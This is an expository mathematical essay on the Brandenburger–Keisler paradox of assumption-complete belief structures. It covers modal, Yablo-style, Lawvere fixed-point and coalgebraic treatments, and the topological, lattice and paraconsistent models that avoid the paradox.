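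This limit does not apply to a structure that represents only some beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler model the game Matching Pennies with four states for each player, one for each combination of two strategies and two types. A player's type determines their beliefs. In one situation, Ann plays up and wrongly assumes that Bob plays left, while Bob correctly assumes that she plays up. The structure describes this without contradiction, although it has holes elsewhere.

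Completeness matters because game theorists have used it to explain why rational players would play in certain ways. Brandenburger, Keisler and Amanda Friedenberg used it in their account of iterated admissibility, a procedure that repeatedly removes weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi used completeness in their account of another procedure, for games in which players move in turn. If everyone can see all the earlier moves and certain payoffs are not tied, both procedures lead to the same outcome as backward induction, which works back from the last move.

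These accounts are compatible with the theorem because they define completeness differently. Game theorists usually represent a belief as a probability distribution, whereas a belief structure records only what a player considers possible. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler used lexicographic probability systems, which are ranked lists of distributions in which a lower one matters only when the higher ones leave a tie. Lee (2009) explains in *Epistemic Foundations of Iterated Admissibility* that completeness then means that every such system is a possible belief. It does not require that, for every first-order formula, there is a state in which a player considers possible exactly the states that satisfy the formula.

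But probability alone does not remove the difficulty. Brandenburger and Keisler attribute the positive results to topological or similar restrictions on the sets that beliefs can be about. They cite Martin Meier, who studied structures into which every other structure maps in exactly one belief-preserving way. Meier proved that such a structure exists for one kind of probability if only certain sets of states need probabilities, but not if every set needs one. Brandenburger and Keisler also obtain complete structures without probabilities by removing negation from the language.

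Because of the theorem, game theorists have to specify which beliefs a complete structure should contain. Brandenburger and Keisler ask whether some logic could specify these beliefs for every game while still expressing rationality and belief in rationality, and whether the resulting structures could support the familiar predictions about play.

### Pacuit's modal reading

The theorem can also be stated in modal logic, where operators such as "Ann believes that" apply to whole statements. "Ann believes that p" is true in a state if p is true in every state that Ann considers possible. Assumption needs a second operator, because "Ann assumes that p" requires p to be true in exactly the states that she considers possible. Lloyd Humberstone had studied this operator in 1987 in his work on the logic of "all and only".

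Pacuit (2007), in *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox*, analysed a language with both operators. He first used neighbourhood models, which directly specify the sets that a player believes in each state rather than deriving them from a possibility relation. He then used hybrid logic, which extends modal logic with names for individual states.

Such names are useful for defining D. To check whether x is in D, we move from Ann's state x to a state that she considers possible for Bob, and then check whether Bob considers x possible. An ordinary modal formula can express the first move but cannot refer back to x. In their modal version, Brandenburger and Keisler add a special symbol and stipulate that it is true in exactly the states in D. A hybrid formula can name the starting state and so define D directly.

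Pacuit showed that the paradox then becomes a theorem of a suitable hybrid logic. The contradiction arises only if we suppose that Ann believes that Bob assumes D, so we can prove in the logic that she does not. On this reading, one combination of beliefs is impossible, much as Russell's set is, but the players' beliefs are not inconsistent.

### A version without self-reference

The original sentence seems circular, because Bob's assumption is about a belief of Ann's that is about Bob's assumption. Karimi (2017; preprint 2016), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, tried to remove the circularity with an idea from Stephen Yablo. Başkent (2018), in *A Yabloesque paradox in epistemic game theory*, offered another version with infinitely many players and a model in a logic that tolerates contradictions.

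Yablo's paradox is an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. If the first sentence is true, all the others are untrue. But then every sentence after the second is untrue, so the second is true, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every sentence on the list, so none can be true. But if none is true, the first is true. A finite list would not be paradoxical, because the last sentence would be trivially true, with nothing after it, and the others would be false.

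Karimi replaces the sentences with pairs of players, A₁ and B₁, A₂ and B₂, and so on. Each Aᵢ believes that Bᵢ assumes that every later Aⱼ believes that Bⱼ's assumption is wrong. Karimi then asks whether A₁ believes that B₁'s assumption is wrong, and derives a contradiction from either answer.

This verbal argument is weaker than the original. Karimi infers that if A₁ believes that B₁'s assumption is right, then it is right, and so A₂ believes that B₂'s assumption is wrong. This step requires A₁ to be right about A₂'s beliefs, which nothing in the story guarantees, whereas the original paradox only required Ann to be right about her own.

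In the formal version, Karimi replaces the pairs with a single Ann and Bob whose beliefs may change over an infinite series of moments. At every moment, Ann believes that Bob assumes that she will be in D at every later moment. Karimi tries to prove that this is impossible, but the published theorems assume that Ann never rules anything out. The paper's definition of a belief structure forbids this, so the theorems apply to no structure. In the preprint, Karimi required only one state in which Ann never rules anything out, but the proof then covers only that state.

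The conclusion is nevertheless correct and has a short proof. Suppose that Ann's state x has the beliefs that Karimi describes.

- If x is outside D at some moment, Ann considers possible a state in which Bob considers x possible. Since Bob's assumption there is that Ann will be in D at every later moment, x is in D at every later moment.
- If x is in D at every later moment, Bob considers x possible in every state that Ann considers possible for him. She considers at least one such state possible, so x is outside D now.

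So x is outside D at a given moment exactly when it is inside D at every later moment. The statements "x is outside D at moment 1", "x is outside D at moment 2" and so on follow Yablo's pattern and lead to the same contradiction.

This shows that the paradox does not need a belief that leads back to itself at the same moment, but self-reference may still be essential. Philosophers still dispute whether Yablo's list is free of circularity, as Karimi acknowledges, and the same dispute applies to Karimi's version. That version also keeps the diagonal, because at each moment D is defined by whether the states that Ann, in state x, considers possible for Bob lead back to x.

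Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof contains no sentence about itself either. They compare their verbal paradox to the liar and their theorem to Russell's paradox. D is an ordinary formula in which x appears twice, once as the state that has beliefs about Bob and once as the state that Bob's beliefs are about. Karimi's version spreads this formula over infinitely many moments, but x still appears in both roles at each moment.

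## How Abramsky and Zvesper derive the paradox from Lawvere's theorem

Applying Lawvere's theorem to the paradox requires a table with a diagonal, which neither Ann's beliefs nor Bob's provides alone. Abramsky and Zvesper combined them into a square table, with Ann's states labelling both rows and columns. Its entries record what Ann thinks Bob might think about her.

Besides asking whether the paradox fits Lawvere's scheme, Abramsky and Zvesper asked where the pattern "Ann believes that Bob assumes that …" comes from, which was unfamiliar from earlier diagonal arguments. They wanted to know whether it reduces to an argument about one person and whether it extends to any number of people. They also asked which belief structures can be complete, and whether other mathematical arguments have versions for several interacting agents. Yanofsky's survey had covered only what Abramsky and Zvesper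 call "one-person" results. These researchers knew of each other's work, since Brandenburger and Keisler thank both Yanofsky and Abramsky in their 2006 paper.

In 2010, Abramsky and Zvesper released a preprint and presented an extended abstract of an early version at LOFT, a conference on logic and game theory. They published a conference version in 2012 and a journal version in 2015. The lemmas and the main theorem are the same in the 2010 and 2012 versions. For the 2012 version, they cut or shortened two introductory reviews, one of categorical logic and one of coalgebra, which is a general theory of systems that change state, and added a paragraph on possible uses of coalgebra in physics, biology and economics. In the journal version, they also cite a paper that applies coalgebra to infinite games.

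### The Basic Lemma and the fixed-point lemma

Brandenburger and Keisler proved that a certain combination of beliefs is impossible. Abramsky and Zvesper turned their argument into a positive statement about fixed points. Let p be a predicate on Ann's states, and suppose that she has a state x₀ with two properties:

1. In x₀, Ann believes that Bob assumes p.
2. In x₀, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible.

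Property 2 rules out the trivial case in which Ann believes everything because she considers nothing possible. The same reasoning as for D shows that an assumption-complete structure has such a state for every p, if the class of predicates contains both p and "Bob assumes p".

Let q(x) be the statement that Rₐ(x, y) and R_b(y, x) both hold for some state y of Bob's. In words, Ann considers it possible that Bob considers her actual state possible. This is the negation of Brandenburger and Keisler's D. The Basic Lemma is that p(x₀) holds if and only if q(x₀) does.

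- Suppose that p(x₀) holds. By property 2, Ann considers some state y possible. In y, Bob assumes p, so he considers every state in p possible, including x₀. So q(x₀) holds.
- Suppose that q(x₀) holds. Then Ann considers possible some state y in which Bob considers x₀ possible. In y, Bob considers only the states in p possible, so x₀ is in p.

The lemma holds for any p, so we can construct p from q. Let O be an operator that turns propositions into propositions, such as negation, and let p(x) be O(q(x)). If Ann has a state x₀ with the two properties for this p, then by the Basic Lemma O(q(x₀)) is equivalent to q(x₀), so q(x₀) is a fixed point of O. Abramsky and Zvesper stress that the definition of p must not mention x₀, because the choice of x₀ depends on p and the definition would be circular.

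If O is negation, then p is D, and a state x₀ with both properties for D would make q(x₀) equivalent to its own negation. No proposition is equivalent to its own negation, so Ann has no such state. This is the central step of Brandenburger and Keisler's proof, and the two halves of the Basic Lemma match the proof's two cases.

There are only four operators on two truth values: identity, constant true, constant false and negation. Only negation lacks a fixed point, so for ordinary belief structures the positive lemma adds nothing to the impossibility result. It becomes useful in settings with more truth values or without negation.

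### From maps to relations

Lawvere's theorem is about maps, but beliefs form a relation, because Ann can consider several of Bob's states possible at once. For sets, this difference is superficial, since a relation on a set X amounts to a map from X × X to {0, 1}.

Other categories may have no object that serves the role of {0, 1}. One example is the category of compact Hausdorff spaces, a class of topological spaces that includes [0, 1]. Its predicates are the closed sets, which contain all their limit points. The set {0} is closed in [0, 1], but the map that sends 0 to 1 and every other number to 0 is not continuous, so it is not an arrow of the category.

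Abramsky and Zvesper therefore restated Lawvere's hypothesis for relations. A relation R on X is weakly point-surjective if, for every predicate p on X, there is a point x such that R(x, y) is equivalent to p(y) for every point y. Every predicate is then a row of the table. They then observed that the theorem still holds if every predicate p agrees with the diagonal at some point x, meaning that R(x, x) is equivalent to p(x). They called this condition very weak point-surjectivity and compared it with a condition in a 1984 paper by Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela.

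Abramsky and Zvesper also had to define a propositional operator without an object of truth values for it to act on. They define it as a rule O that acts on the predicates of every object and is compatible with substitution, meaning that applying O to p(x) and then replacing x with c gives the same result as replacing x with c first and then applying O.

The relational version of Lawvere's theorem is that if R is very weakly point-surjective, every such operator has a fixed point. To prove this for an operator O, let P(x) be O(R(x, x)). Since R is very weakly point-surjective, P agrees with the diagonal R(x, x) at some point c. So O(R(c, c)) is equivalent to R(c, c), which is therefore a fixed point of O.

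The proof is short because the hypothesis is close to the conclusion. The negated diagonal disagrees with the diagonal everywhere, and the hypothesis is that no predicate does. The harder step is showing that the beliefs of two players would satisfy this hypothesis if their structure were complete.

### Composing Ann's beliefs with Bob's

The composite of Rₐ and R_b is a relation R on Ann's states. R(x, x′) holds if Bob has a state y such that Rₐ(x, y) and R_b(y, x′), meaning that Ann, in state x, considers it possible that Bob considers x′ possible. Row x of the table is the union of the sets that Bob assumes in the states Ann considers possible in x. The diagonal is q, since R(x, x) is the same statement as q(x).

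Suppose x₀ has the two properties for a predicate p. Bob assumes p in every state that Ann considers possible, so each of these states contributes the same set, p, to row x₀. There is at least one such state, so row x₀ is p. If Ann has a suitable x₀ for every predicate, then every predicate is a row, and the relational version of Lawvere's theorem applies. In their lemma, Abramsky and Zvesper claim only that R is very weakly point-surjective, which is all they need, but the argument shows that the whole row equals p.

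D is the flipped diagonal of this table, so it cannot be one of the rows. But if Ann believed that Bob assumes D, while considering at least one of his states possible, D would be a row, and this contradiction is the paradox.

The table also gives slightly more than the original result. Ann has no state in which D is exactly the set of states she thinks Bob might consider possible. This also rules out states in which she is unsure what Bob assumes but the different assumptions she has in mind together make up D.

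### An example with two states each

Consider a structure in which Ann and Bob have the following beliefs.

| State | Considers possible |
|---|---|
| a₁ | b₁ |
| a₂ | b₂ |
| b₁ | a₂ |
| b₂ | a₁ and a₂ |

In a₁, Ann considers only b₁ possible, and in b₁ Bob considers only a₂ possible, so the composite relates a₁ only to a₂. In a₂, Ann considers only b₂ possible, and in b₂ Bob considers both a₁ and a₂ possible, so the composite relates a₂ to both.

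| Composite | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | **0** | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal is (0, 1), and flipping it gives (1, 0), which stands for the set {a₁}. This set is D, and it is not a row of the table. Bob does not assume it either, because he assumes {a₂} in b₁ and {a₁, a₂} in b₂.

The Basic Lemma still holds for the predicates that Bob does assume. For example, let p be {a₁, a₂}. Bob assumes p in b₂, and in a₂ Ann believes that he assumes p. Since a₂ is in p, the lemma implies that in a₂ Ann considers it possible that Bob considers a₂ possible. The 1 in the bottom right corner confirms this.

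We could try to fill the gap by giving Bob a third state, b₃, in which he assumes {a₁}. This causes no contradiction, because Ann never considers b₃ possible and D is still {a₁}. Bob now assumes D in b₃, but Ann has no state in which she believes that he does. So we give her a third state, a₃, in which she considers only b₃ possible. We then have to decide whether Bob considers a₃ possible in b₃.

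- If he does not, then a₃ is in D, which becomes {a₁, a₃}. But in b₃ Bob assumes only {a₁}.
- If he does, then a₃ is not in D, which remains {a₁}. But in b₃ Bob now assumes {a₁, a₃}.

Either way, Bob's assumption in b₃ differs from D at a₃. As in Cantor's table, the addition creates a new diagonal cell.

### Regular logic

Abramsky and Zvesper also showed that the argument requires only regular logic. Every statement in regular logic has the form "if φ, then ψ" and is understood to hold for all values of the variables. The formulas φ and ψ can combine basic statements with "and" and "there exists", but not with "or", "not", "for all" or a further "if".

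"Ann believes that Bob assumes p" seems to need more than this, since the definitions of believing and assuming both contain "for every state". But the outer form of a regular statement already covers all values of the variables. If c is a name for the state x₀, the two properties become three regular statements:

1. If Rₐ(c, y) and R_b(y, x), then p(x).
2. If Rₐ(c, y) and p(x), then R_b(y, x).
3. There exists a y such that Rₐ(c, y).

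Putting c in place of x in statement 1 shows that q(c) implies p(c). Doing the same in statement 2, and taking y from statement 3, shows that p(c) implies q(c). Together, these implications give the Basic Lemma again. Negation is not part of regular logic, and it enters only when we choose it as the operator O.

This derivation shows that the paradox does not depend on the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Brandenburger and Keisler's proof uses this law when it splits into two cases. Regular logic is part of both classical logic and intuitionistic logic, which does not assume the law. In both, a proposition equivalent to its own negation leads to a contradiction.

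Using regular logic also makes the result more general, because its rules are valid in any regular category. Abramsky and Zvesper describe regular categories as exactly those with a good calculus of relations. Examples include the categories of sets, of compact Hausdorff spaces, and of groups or other algebraic structures defined by equations. The players' states can therefore form such a space or algebra, provided that the players' belief relations respect its structure.

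The analysis also shows what a language must lack to avoid the paradox. In compact Hausdorff spaces, the complement of a closed set is usually not closed, so negation is not an operator on predicates. The other three operators remain, and each has a fixed point. More generally, Abramsky and Zvesper consider propositions ordered so that every collection of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If O preserves this order, a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that O has a fixed point. Languages without negation have only operators of this kind, so the argument yields no contradiction in them. Brandenburger and Keisler had already found that if a structure is complete for its language without negation, that language can express q but not D.

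The relational version of Lawvere's theorem does not need "there exists", and it holds in some categories that are not regular. The two-person argument needs a richer setting because it composes relations, and composition uses "there exists", since R(x, x′) requires some state of Bob's to link x with x′.

Roberts later put Lawvere's theorem into regular logic differently. He kept maps instead of relations, but allowed the label of the required row to depend on a parameter, so the fixed point depends on that parameter too. Abramsky and Zvesper instead require a definite point c for each predicate.

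### Longer chains of believers

The same method works for more than two people. Suppose Ann has beliefs about Bob, Bob has beliefs about Carol, and Carol has beliefs about Ann. The composite of the three relations is again a table with Ann's states as both rows and columns. The entry for x and x′ is 1 if x leads to x′ through one of Bob's states and then one of Carol's.

For each predicate p on her own states, Ann now needs a state that meets three conditions:

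- She believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes p.
- She considers at least one of Bob's states possible.
- She believes that Bob considers at least one of Carol's states possible.

If we follow Ann's beliefs from such a state to Bob and then to Carol, Carol assumes p in every state we reach, and the last two conditions ensure that we reach at least one. The row for Ann's state is therefore p, and negating the diagonal leads to a contradiction as before. The corresponding sentence would be "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes that Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol's assumption is wrong."

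In a chain of any length, only the last person has to assume something, while the others need only believe. Abramsky and Zvesper write that Lawvere's hypothesis "propagates back along belief chains". For example, if Carol's beliefs about Ann satisfy the hypothesis, suitable beliefs held by Bob and then by Ann carry it back to Ann.

The chain can also be shortened to Ann alone, with beliefs about her own states. Her relation then already gives a square table, so no composition is necessary. The word "believes" is no longer needed, and the hypothesis is that for every predicate she has a state that assumes it. The flipped diagonal is the set of states that do not consider themselves possible. This is Russell's set with "considers possible" in place of "has as a member". Abramsky and Zvesper conclude that "One-person BK is (relational) Lawvere!", where BK stands for the Brandenburger–Keisler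 argument.

This qualifies Brandenburger and Keisler's view that the problem is essentially multiplayer. They considered players with beliefs only about each other, so Ann's relation leads from her states to Bob's, and getting back requires a second relation. But a player with beliefs about herself needs only one relation to get back to her own states, and Brandenburger and Keisler themselves cite a one-player impossibility result from 1999 by Huynh and Szentes. The paradox requires a closed loop of beliefs, which takes at least two players if none has beliefs about herself.

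### Why Ann believes and Bob assumes

Abramsky and Zvesper also asked exactly what conditions Ann's beliefs must meet for the composite to be complete. They used sets, each with a chosen class of nonempty predicates. They call a relation from A to B belief-complete if, for every predicate p in the class for B, there is a state in A at which the agent believes p and considers at least one state in B possible. Belief-completeness is weaker than assumption-completeness.

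Let R be a relation from A to B and S a relation from B to a third set C. The composite of R and S is assumption-complete if three conditions hold:

- R is belief-complete.
- S is assumption-complete.
- For every predicate p in the class for C, the set of states in B that assume p belongs to the class for B.

As before, some state in A believes that p is assumed, so every state it considers possible contributes p to the believing state's row. The third condition ensures that "assumes p" is among the predicates R must cover.

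Their main theorem is that R is belief-complete if and only if its composite with every S that meets the other two conditions is assumption-complete.

To prove the remaining direction, suppose that R is not belief-complete. Then there is a predicate p on B such that every state in A either considers nothing possible or considers some state outside p possible. Let C be {0, 1}, and let S relate each state in p to 1 and each state outside p to 0. Let {1} be the only predicate in the class for C. The states in B that assume {1} are exactly those in p, and p is not empty, so S meets both conditions. A state in A that considers nothing possible has an empty row in the composite, and a state that considers some state outside p possible has a row containing 0. So no state in A has {1} as its row, and the composite is not assumption-complete.

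Abramsky and Zvesper call this a "rather definitive analysis" of why the paradox takes the form it does. It explains why Bob assumes and Ann believes. Bob must assume p because his states supply the contents of the rows, and if he merely believed p, they would supply only part of it. Ann needs to pick out only some of the states in which Bob assumes p.

But the theorem shows that belief is necessary only if Ann's relation has to work with every possible S. In the paradox, S is Bob's own relation, which leads back to Ann's states. For a particular S, the composite can be complete without belief-completeness. Suppose Bob assumes {a₁} in b₁, {a₂} in b₂, and {a₁, a₂} in b₃, and Ann always considers exactly b₁ and b₂ possible. If {a₁, a₂} is the only predicate that has to appear as a row, the composite is complete, because {a₁, a₂} is the union of the sets Bob assumes in b₁ and b₂. Yet Ann never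 believes that Bob assumes {a₁, a₂}, since he does so only in b₃.

Abramsky and Zvesper point out a related limit of their proof, which relies on the freedom to choose any collection of predicates on a set. They say that a more general result would be useful. In game theory, the predicates usually come from a language or a topology, so the very small class used in the proof might not be available.

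The restriction to nonempty predicates also matters, because D does not have to be a row if it is empty. For example, the composite in the earlier structure with one state for each player is assumption-complete without contradiction. With this restriction, the proof still needs Brandenburger and Keisler's extra argument that D is not empty.

### What the reduction adds to the original proof

Abramsky and Zvesper's reduction does not make the theorem easier to prove for ordinary belief structures. The original proof is already short, and the proof of the Basic Lemma follows it almost line by line. The relational version of Lawvere's theorem adds only a short step.

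The division is still informative, because one part turns two players' beliefs into a single square table and the other is the diagonal argument that Lawvere had already isolated. The table shows why the theorem needs "assumes" and why both players' beliefs have to be complete. If the players only believe the predicates, the rows need not match them, and if only one player's beliefs are complete, the table may lack rows. The table also makes it almost immediate to extend the result to longer chains, whereas the original proof gives little indication of how to add a third player.

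Brandenburger and Keisler list places where a hole must occur, but the reduction gives no such list. It shows that D cannot be a row of the composite, which does not determine whether Bob never assumes D or whether he does and Ann never believes that he does. In the two-state example, adding b₃ moved the problem from Bob's beliefs to Ann's without changing the composite.

Abramsky and Zvesper claim substantial answers to their questions about the form of the paradox, how it extends to more people and how to construct complete structures. They claim only that the paradox is a good place to start on their broadest question, whether mathematical arguments in general have interactive versions. They also leave for later a closer study of how game theorists use completeness to justify their predictions about play.

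## Belief models that avoid the paradox

In any belief structure, if Ann considers something possible in a state, she cannot believe in that state that Bob assumes D. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) therefore treats the paradox as an example of an unbelievable formula. If completeness covers the empty predicate, as in Abramsky and Zvesper's definition, a complete structure must leave out either D or "Bob assumes D", and how useful the structure is depends on what else it leaves out.

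### Languages without negation

With the truth value 0 ranked below 1, an operator is monotone if raising an input never lowers its output. Identity and the two constant operators are monotone, but negation is not, because raising its input from 0 to 1 lowers its output from 1 to 0. "And", "or", "for every" and "for some" are also monotone, so any operator built from them alone is monotone.

A monotone operator O has a fixed point if every collection of values has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. This is the Tarski–Knaster theorem, which Abramsky and Zvesper use to explain why such languages escape the paradox. One fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all the values v for which O(v) ≤ v.

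1. For each such v, m ≤ v, so O(m) ≤ O(v) ≤ v. Since O(m) lies below every such v, O(m) ≤ m.
2. Applying O to both sides gives O(O(m)) ≤ O(m), so O(m) is itself one of the values v. Hence m ≤ O(m), and the two are equal.

| Operator on {0, 1} | Values v with O(v) ≤ v | m | O(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

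For negation, line 1 gives 0 ≤ 1, which is true, but line 2 fails because negation reverses the inequality.

Monotonicity cannot fully explain Brandenburger and Keisler's positive result, however, because their language without negation includes "assumes", and a player who assumes P does not assume any larger predicate. The language can therefore even negate some sentences. For example, suppose Bob can play left or right, and let S be a sentence that does not depend on either player's state. Then S is negated by the claim that Ann has a state in which she assumes "Bob plays left, or S" and believes that Bob plays left.

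If S is false, the claim only requires a state in which Ann assumes that Bob plays left, and a complete structure has one. If S is true, Ann would have to believe that Bob plays left while considering all of his states possible, including those in which he plays right, which is impossible. The claim is therefore true exactly when S is false.

This trick does not define D, the negation of q(x). D depends on Ann's state x, but Brandenburger and Keisler let Ann assume only formulas about Bob's state. Their proof that the language avoids the paradox relies on topology.

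### Brandenburger and Keisler's topological structure

Brandenburger and Keisler's construction uses compact metrizable spaces, such as finite sets and [0, 1]. The topology of such a space comes from a distance, and every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The compact subsets of such a space are exactly its closed subsets.

As in the Matching Pennies example, each state combines a strategy with a type. The strategies may form any compact metrizable space. The types are the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. These form the Cantor space, in which two sequences are close if they have many initial terms in common.

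The nonempty compact sets of Bob's states also form a compact metrizable space, in which two sets are close if every point of each is close to some point of the other. There is a continuous surjection from the Cantor space onto any such space, by a standard theorem. Brandenburger and Keisler use one such map to assign a nonempty compact set of Bob's states to each of Ann's types, and another to assign a nonempty compact set of Ann's states to each of Bob's types. Every nonempty compact set of either player's states then has a type of the other player that assumes it.

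They then show that every formula without negation defines a compact set. The basic relations of the structure are compact, and "and", "or" and the quantifiers preserve compactness. For a compact set Y, the states in which Ann assumes Y form a closed set, because a continuous map sends exactly those states to the single point Y. A similar argument works for "believes". The argument fails for negation because the complement of a closed set is usually not closed.

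D is not closed in this structure, since otherwise both D and "Bob assumes D" would be among the predicates that the players can assume. So some sequence of states in D converges to a state outside D. Ann is certain at every state in the sequence that Bob rules out her actual state, but she is not certain of this at the limit state.

### Type sets as solutions to an equation

Abramsky and Zvesper looked for a general way to construct complete structures. Let Sₐ and S_b be the players' strategy sets, and let P(X) be the collection of permitted predicates on X. They sought type sets Tₐ and T_b that satisfy

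Tₐ ≅ P(S_b × T_b) and T_b ≅ P(Sₐ × Tₐ),

where ≅ means that the two sides match one to one, in a way that respects any structure they carry. Each of Ann's types then assumes a different permitted predicate on Bob's states, and no permitted predicate is left over. Brandenburger and Keisler's surjections, by contrast, allow several types to assume the same set.

Computer scientists call such conditions domain equations and use them to model programs that can take other programs as input. If P(X) contained every subset of X, the equations would have no solution, because by Cantor's theorem Tₐ and T_b would each have to be larger than the other.

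For suitable P, the equations have a standard solution called a final coalgebra. Here, a coalgebra is a pair of type sets with maps sending each type to a permitted predicate on the other player's states. It is final if every other coalgebra maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs. Joachim Lambek proved that the maps of a final coalgebra are isomorphisms, so its type sets solve the equations.

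Game theorists had already constructed similar structures for probabilistic beliefs. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet gave the first construction that required only measurable sets, and Larry Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo later recast it in terms of final coalgebras. Heifetz and Samet also showed that no such structure exists for models of knowledge, and Meier extended this result to possibility relations in general.

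One can often reach a final coalgebra in stages. Suppose that each player has one strategy, so that states and types coincide, and that P(X) contains every subset of X at the finite stages.

- Stage 0 has one type for each player, which carries no information.
- Stage 1 has two types. One considers nothing possible, and the other considers something possible. Call them N and M.
- Stage 2 has four types, which assume ∅, {N}, {M} and {N, M}.
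- Stage 3 has 16 types, one for each set of stage 2 types.

The next stage has 65,536 types. Each type refines one type from the previous stage. At stage 2, for example, ∅ refines N and the other three types refine M. Of the 16 types at stage 3, one refines ∅, one refines {N}, seven refine {M} and seven refine {N, M}.

These numbers depend on the empty predicate. Without it, if each player has one strategy, there is only one type at every stage, and the result is the one-state structure that Brandenburger and Keisler exclude. Two strategies per player would give 1, 3 and then 63 types without the empty predicate.

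Stage ω comes after all the finite stages. Its types are infinite sequences with one type from each finite stage, each refining the one before. If applying P again changes nothing, stage ω is the final coalgebra; otherwise the construction continues.

### Three ways to restrict predicates

Abramsky and Zvesper apply this method in three settings.

| Setting | Permitted predicates | Stages needed |
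|---|---|---|
| Sets | Subsets with fewer than κ members | ω + ω for finite subsets |
| Stone spaces | Closed subsets | ω |
| Algebraic lattices | Scott-closed subsets, or compact upward-closed subsets | ω |

For sets, κ is an infinite number such that any set with fewer than κ members also has fewer than κ subsets. Each type that believes P assumes a subset of P, so "Ann believes P" is small whenever P is small. The simplest case permits only finite subsets.

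A limit on size excludes some ordinary assumptions. If players can assume only finite sets of states, Bob has infinitely many types, and so infinitely many states in which he plays left. Ann can believe that he plays left only if she also rules out all but finitely many of his types, so she cannot assume just that he plays left. Nor can she assume the set of all his states, which is the simplest of the holes that Brandenburger and Keisler list.

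Stone spaces are compact Hausdorff spaces in which, for any two points, some set that is both open and closed contains one but not the other. The Cantor space is an example. If the strategy sets are finite, the finite stages are the same as in the finite-subset construction, because every subset of a finite Stone space is closed. At stage ω, each type matches a closed set of the other player's states, so the closed-subset construction stops there. Some of these closed sets are infinite, so the finite-subset construction has to discard the types that match them, then the types that consider discarded types possible, and so on through a second infinite run of stages.

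The final coalgebra for Stone spaces is closely related to Brandenburger and Keisler's structure, but has exactly one type for each closed set. In both, applying "and", "or", the quantifiers, "believes" or "assumes" to permitted predicates gives another permitted predicate.

Algebraic lattices come from domain theory, the branch of computer science that developed domain equations. Their elements have an order, often read as an order of information, and every element is a limit of elements that are finite in a certain sense. A Scott-closed set contains everything below each of its members and the limit of every rising sequence in it. With one strategy each, the stages now have 1, 2, 3 and 4 types, and the final coalgebra is simple enough to write down. Each player's types are

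0, 1, 2, …, ∞.

A player of type n considers exactly the types below n possible, and a player of type ∞ considers every type possible. The Scott-closed sets are ∅, the sets {0, …, n} and the set of all types. Type 0 assumes ∅, type n + 1 assumes {0, …, n}, and type ∞ assumes the set of all types, so the structure is complete.

If Ann is of finite type n, she considers only lower types possible for Bob. In each of those types, Bob considers only still lower types possible for her, so he rules out n. Every finite type is therefore in D. If Ann is of type ∞, she considers it possible that Bob is also of type ∞ and considers her type possible, so ∞ is not in D. Thus D is {0, 1, 2, …}, which is not Scott-closed because it lacks its limit ∞, and no type assumes D.

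This structure avoids the paradox but severely limits what Ann can believe about Bob's assumptions. Bob assumes {0, 1} only in type 2, but whenever Ann considers type 2 possible, she also considers types 0 and 1 possible. She therefore cannot believe that he assumes {0, 1} unless she considers nothing possible, and the same is true of every other nonempty predicate. Abramsky and Zvesper acknowledge that in lattices one must sometimes enlarge a predicate to include everything below or above its members. Here, that enlarges "Bob assumes {0, 1}" from {2} to {0, 1, 2}, which is a much weaker statement about Bob. The Stone space construction does not have this drawback.

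### Başkent's changes to set theory and logic

All three settings keep ordinary logic and restrict the predicates. Başkent's *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox* (2015) instead changes the set theory or the logic and offers models in which, according to its abstract, "the paradox is solved". Karimi's 2016 preprint *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox* describes the same work as showing that the paradox persists in both frameworks, but with different properties.

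The set-theoretic approach uses non-well-founded sets, which can be members of themselves. Başkent (2012), in *Some Non-Classical Methods in Epistemic Logic and Games*, treats each state as the set of states considered possible there, so a state w where only w is considered possible is the set {w}. Başkent does not expect this to remove the paradox, since Russell's argument also works for non-well-founded sets.

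The change achieves little by itself, as the state w = {w} shows. If w belongs to Ann, it contains none of Bob's states, so in w she believes everything about Bob, including that he assumes D. A state in which she considers nothing possible has the same effect in ordinary set theory, and Brandenburger and Keisler exclude such states for this reason.

Başkent also concludes that a player in w assumes exactly the statements that are false at w. This holds only if we check the definition of "assumes" at the members of w and ignore all other states. Under Brandenburger and Keisler's definition, a player who assumes P must consider every state in P possible, so Ann could assume only a predicate that is true in none of Bob's states. The paradox depends on this requirement. Circular types also don't require the new set theory. In the lattice example, a player of type ∞ considers it possible that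 the other player is of type ∞.

Başkent's other approach uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Topological versions of this logic can interpret each statement as a closed set and "not P" as the smallest closed set containing every state outside P. A state on the boundary of P then satisfies both P and "not P". In the lattice example, q is true only in type ∞. If we give the types the topology in which 0, 1, 2, … converge to ∞, then "not q" is true in every type, including ∞. The paradox arises because the Basic Lemma requires q and "not q" to have the same truth value in some state, which is normally impossible. Here, both are true in type ∞.

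In return, one must accept that Ann can both consider and not consider it possible that Bob considers her state possible. In the talk abstract *Paraconsistent Topologies for Games*, Başkent proposes allowing such inconsistent beliefs and assumptions, and claims that this makes some of the impossible cases possible. Başkent also promises to recover backward induction under certain assumptions. But a game theorist would still have to explain how a player with contradictory beliefs chooses a strategy. The language must also not be able to express "P is false and not also true", because that statement has a different truth value from P in every state and would bring the paradox back.

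### Whether restricted completeness is enough

In Brandenburger and Keisler's topological structure, completeness means that the players can assume every nonempty closed predicate. For finite games, these can include both rationality and irrationality, each described without negation. A strategy is rational here if no alternative does better against everything that the player considers possible. In the earlier game, Ann and Bob each get 1 only for up and left or down and right. Ann is therefore rational if she plays up and considers left possible, or plays down and considers right possible. She is irrational if she plays up and believes that Bob plays right, or plays down and believes that he plays left.

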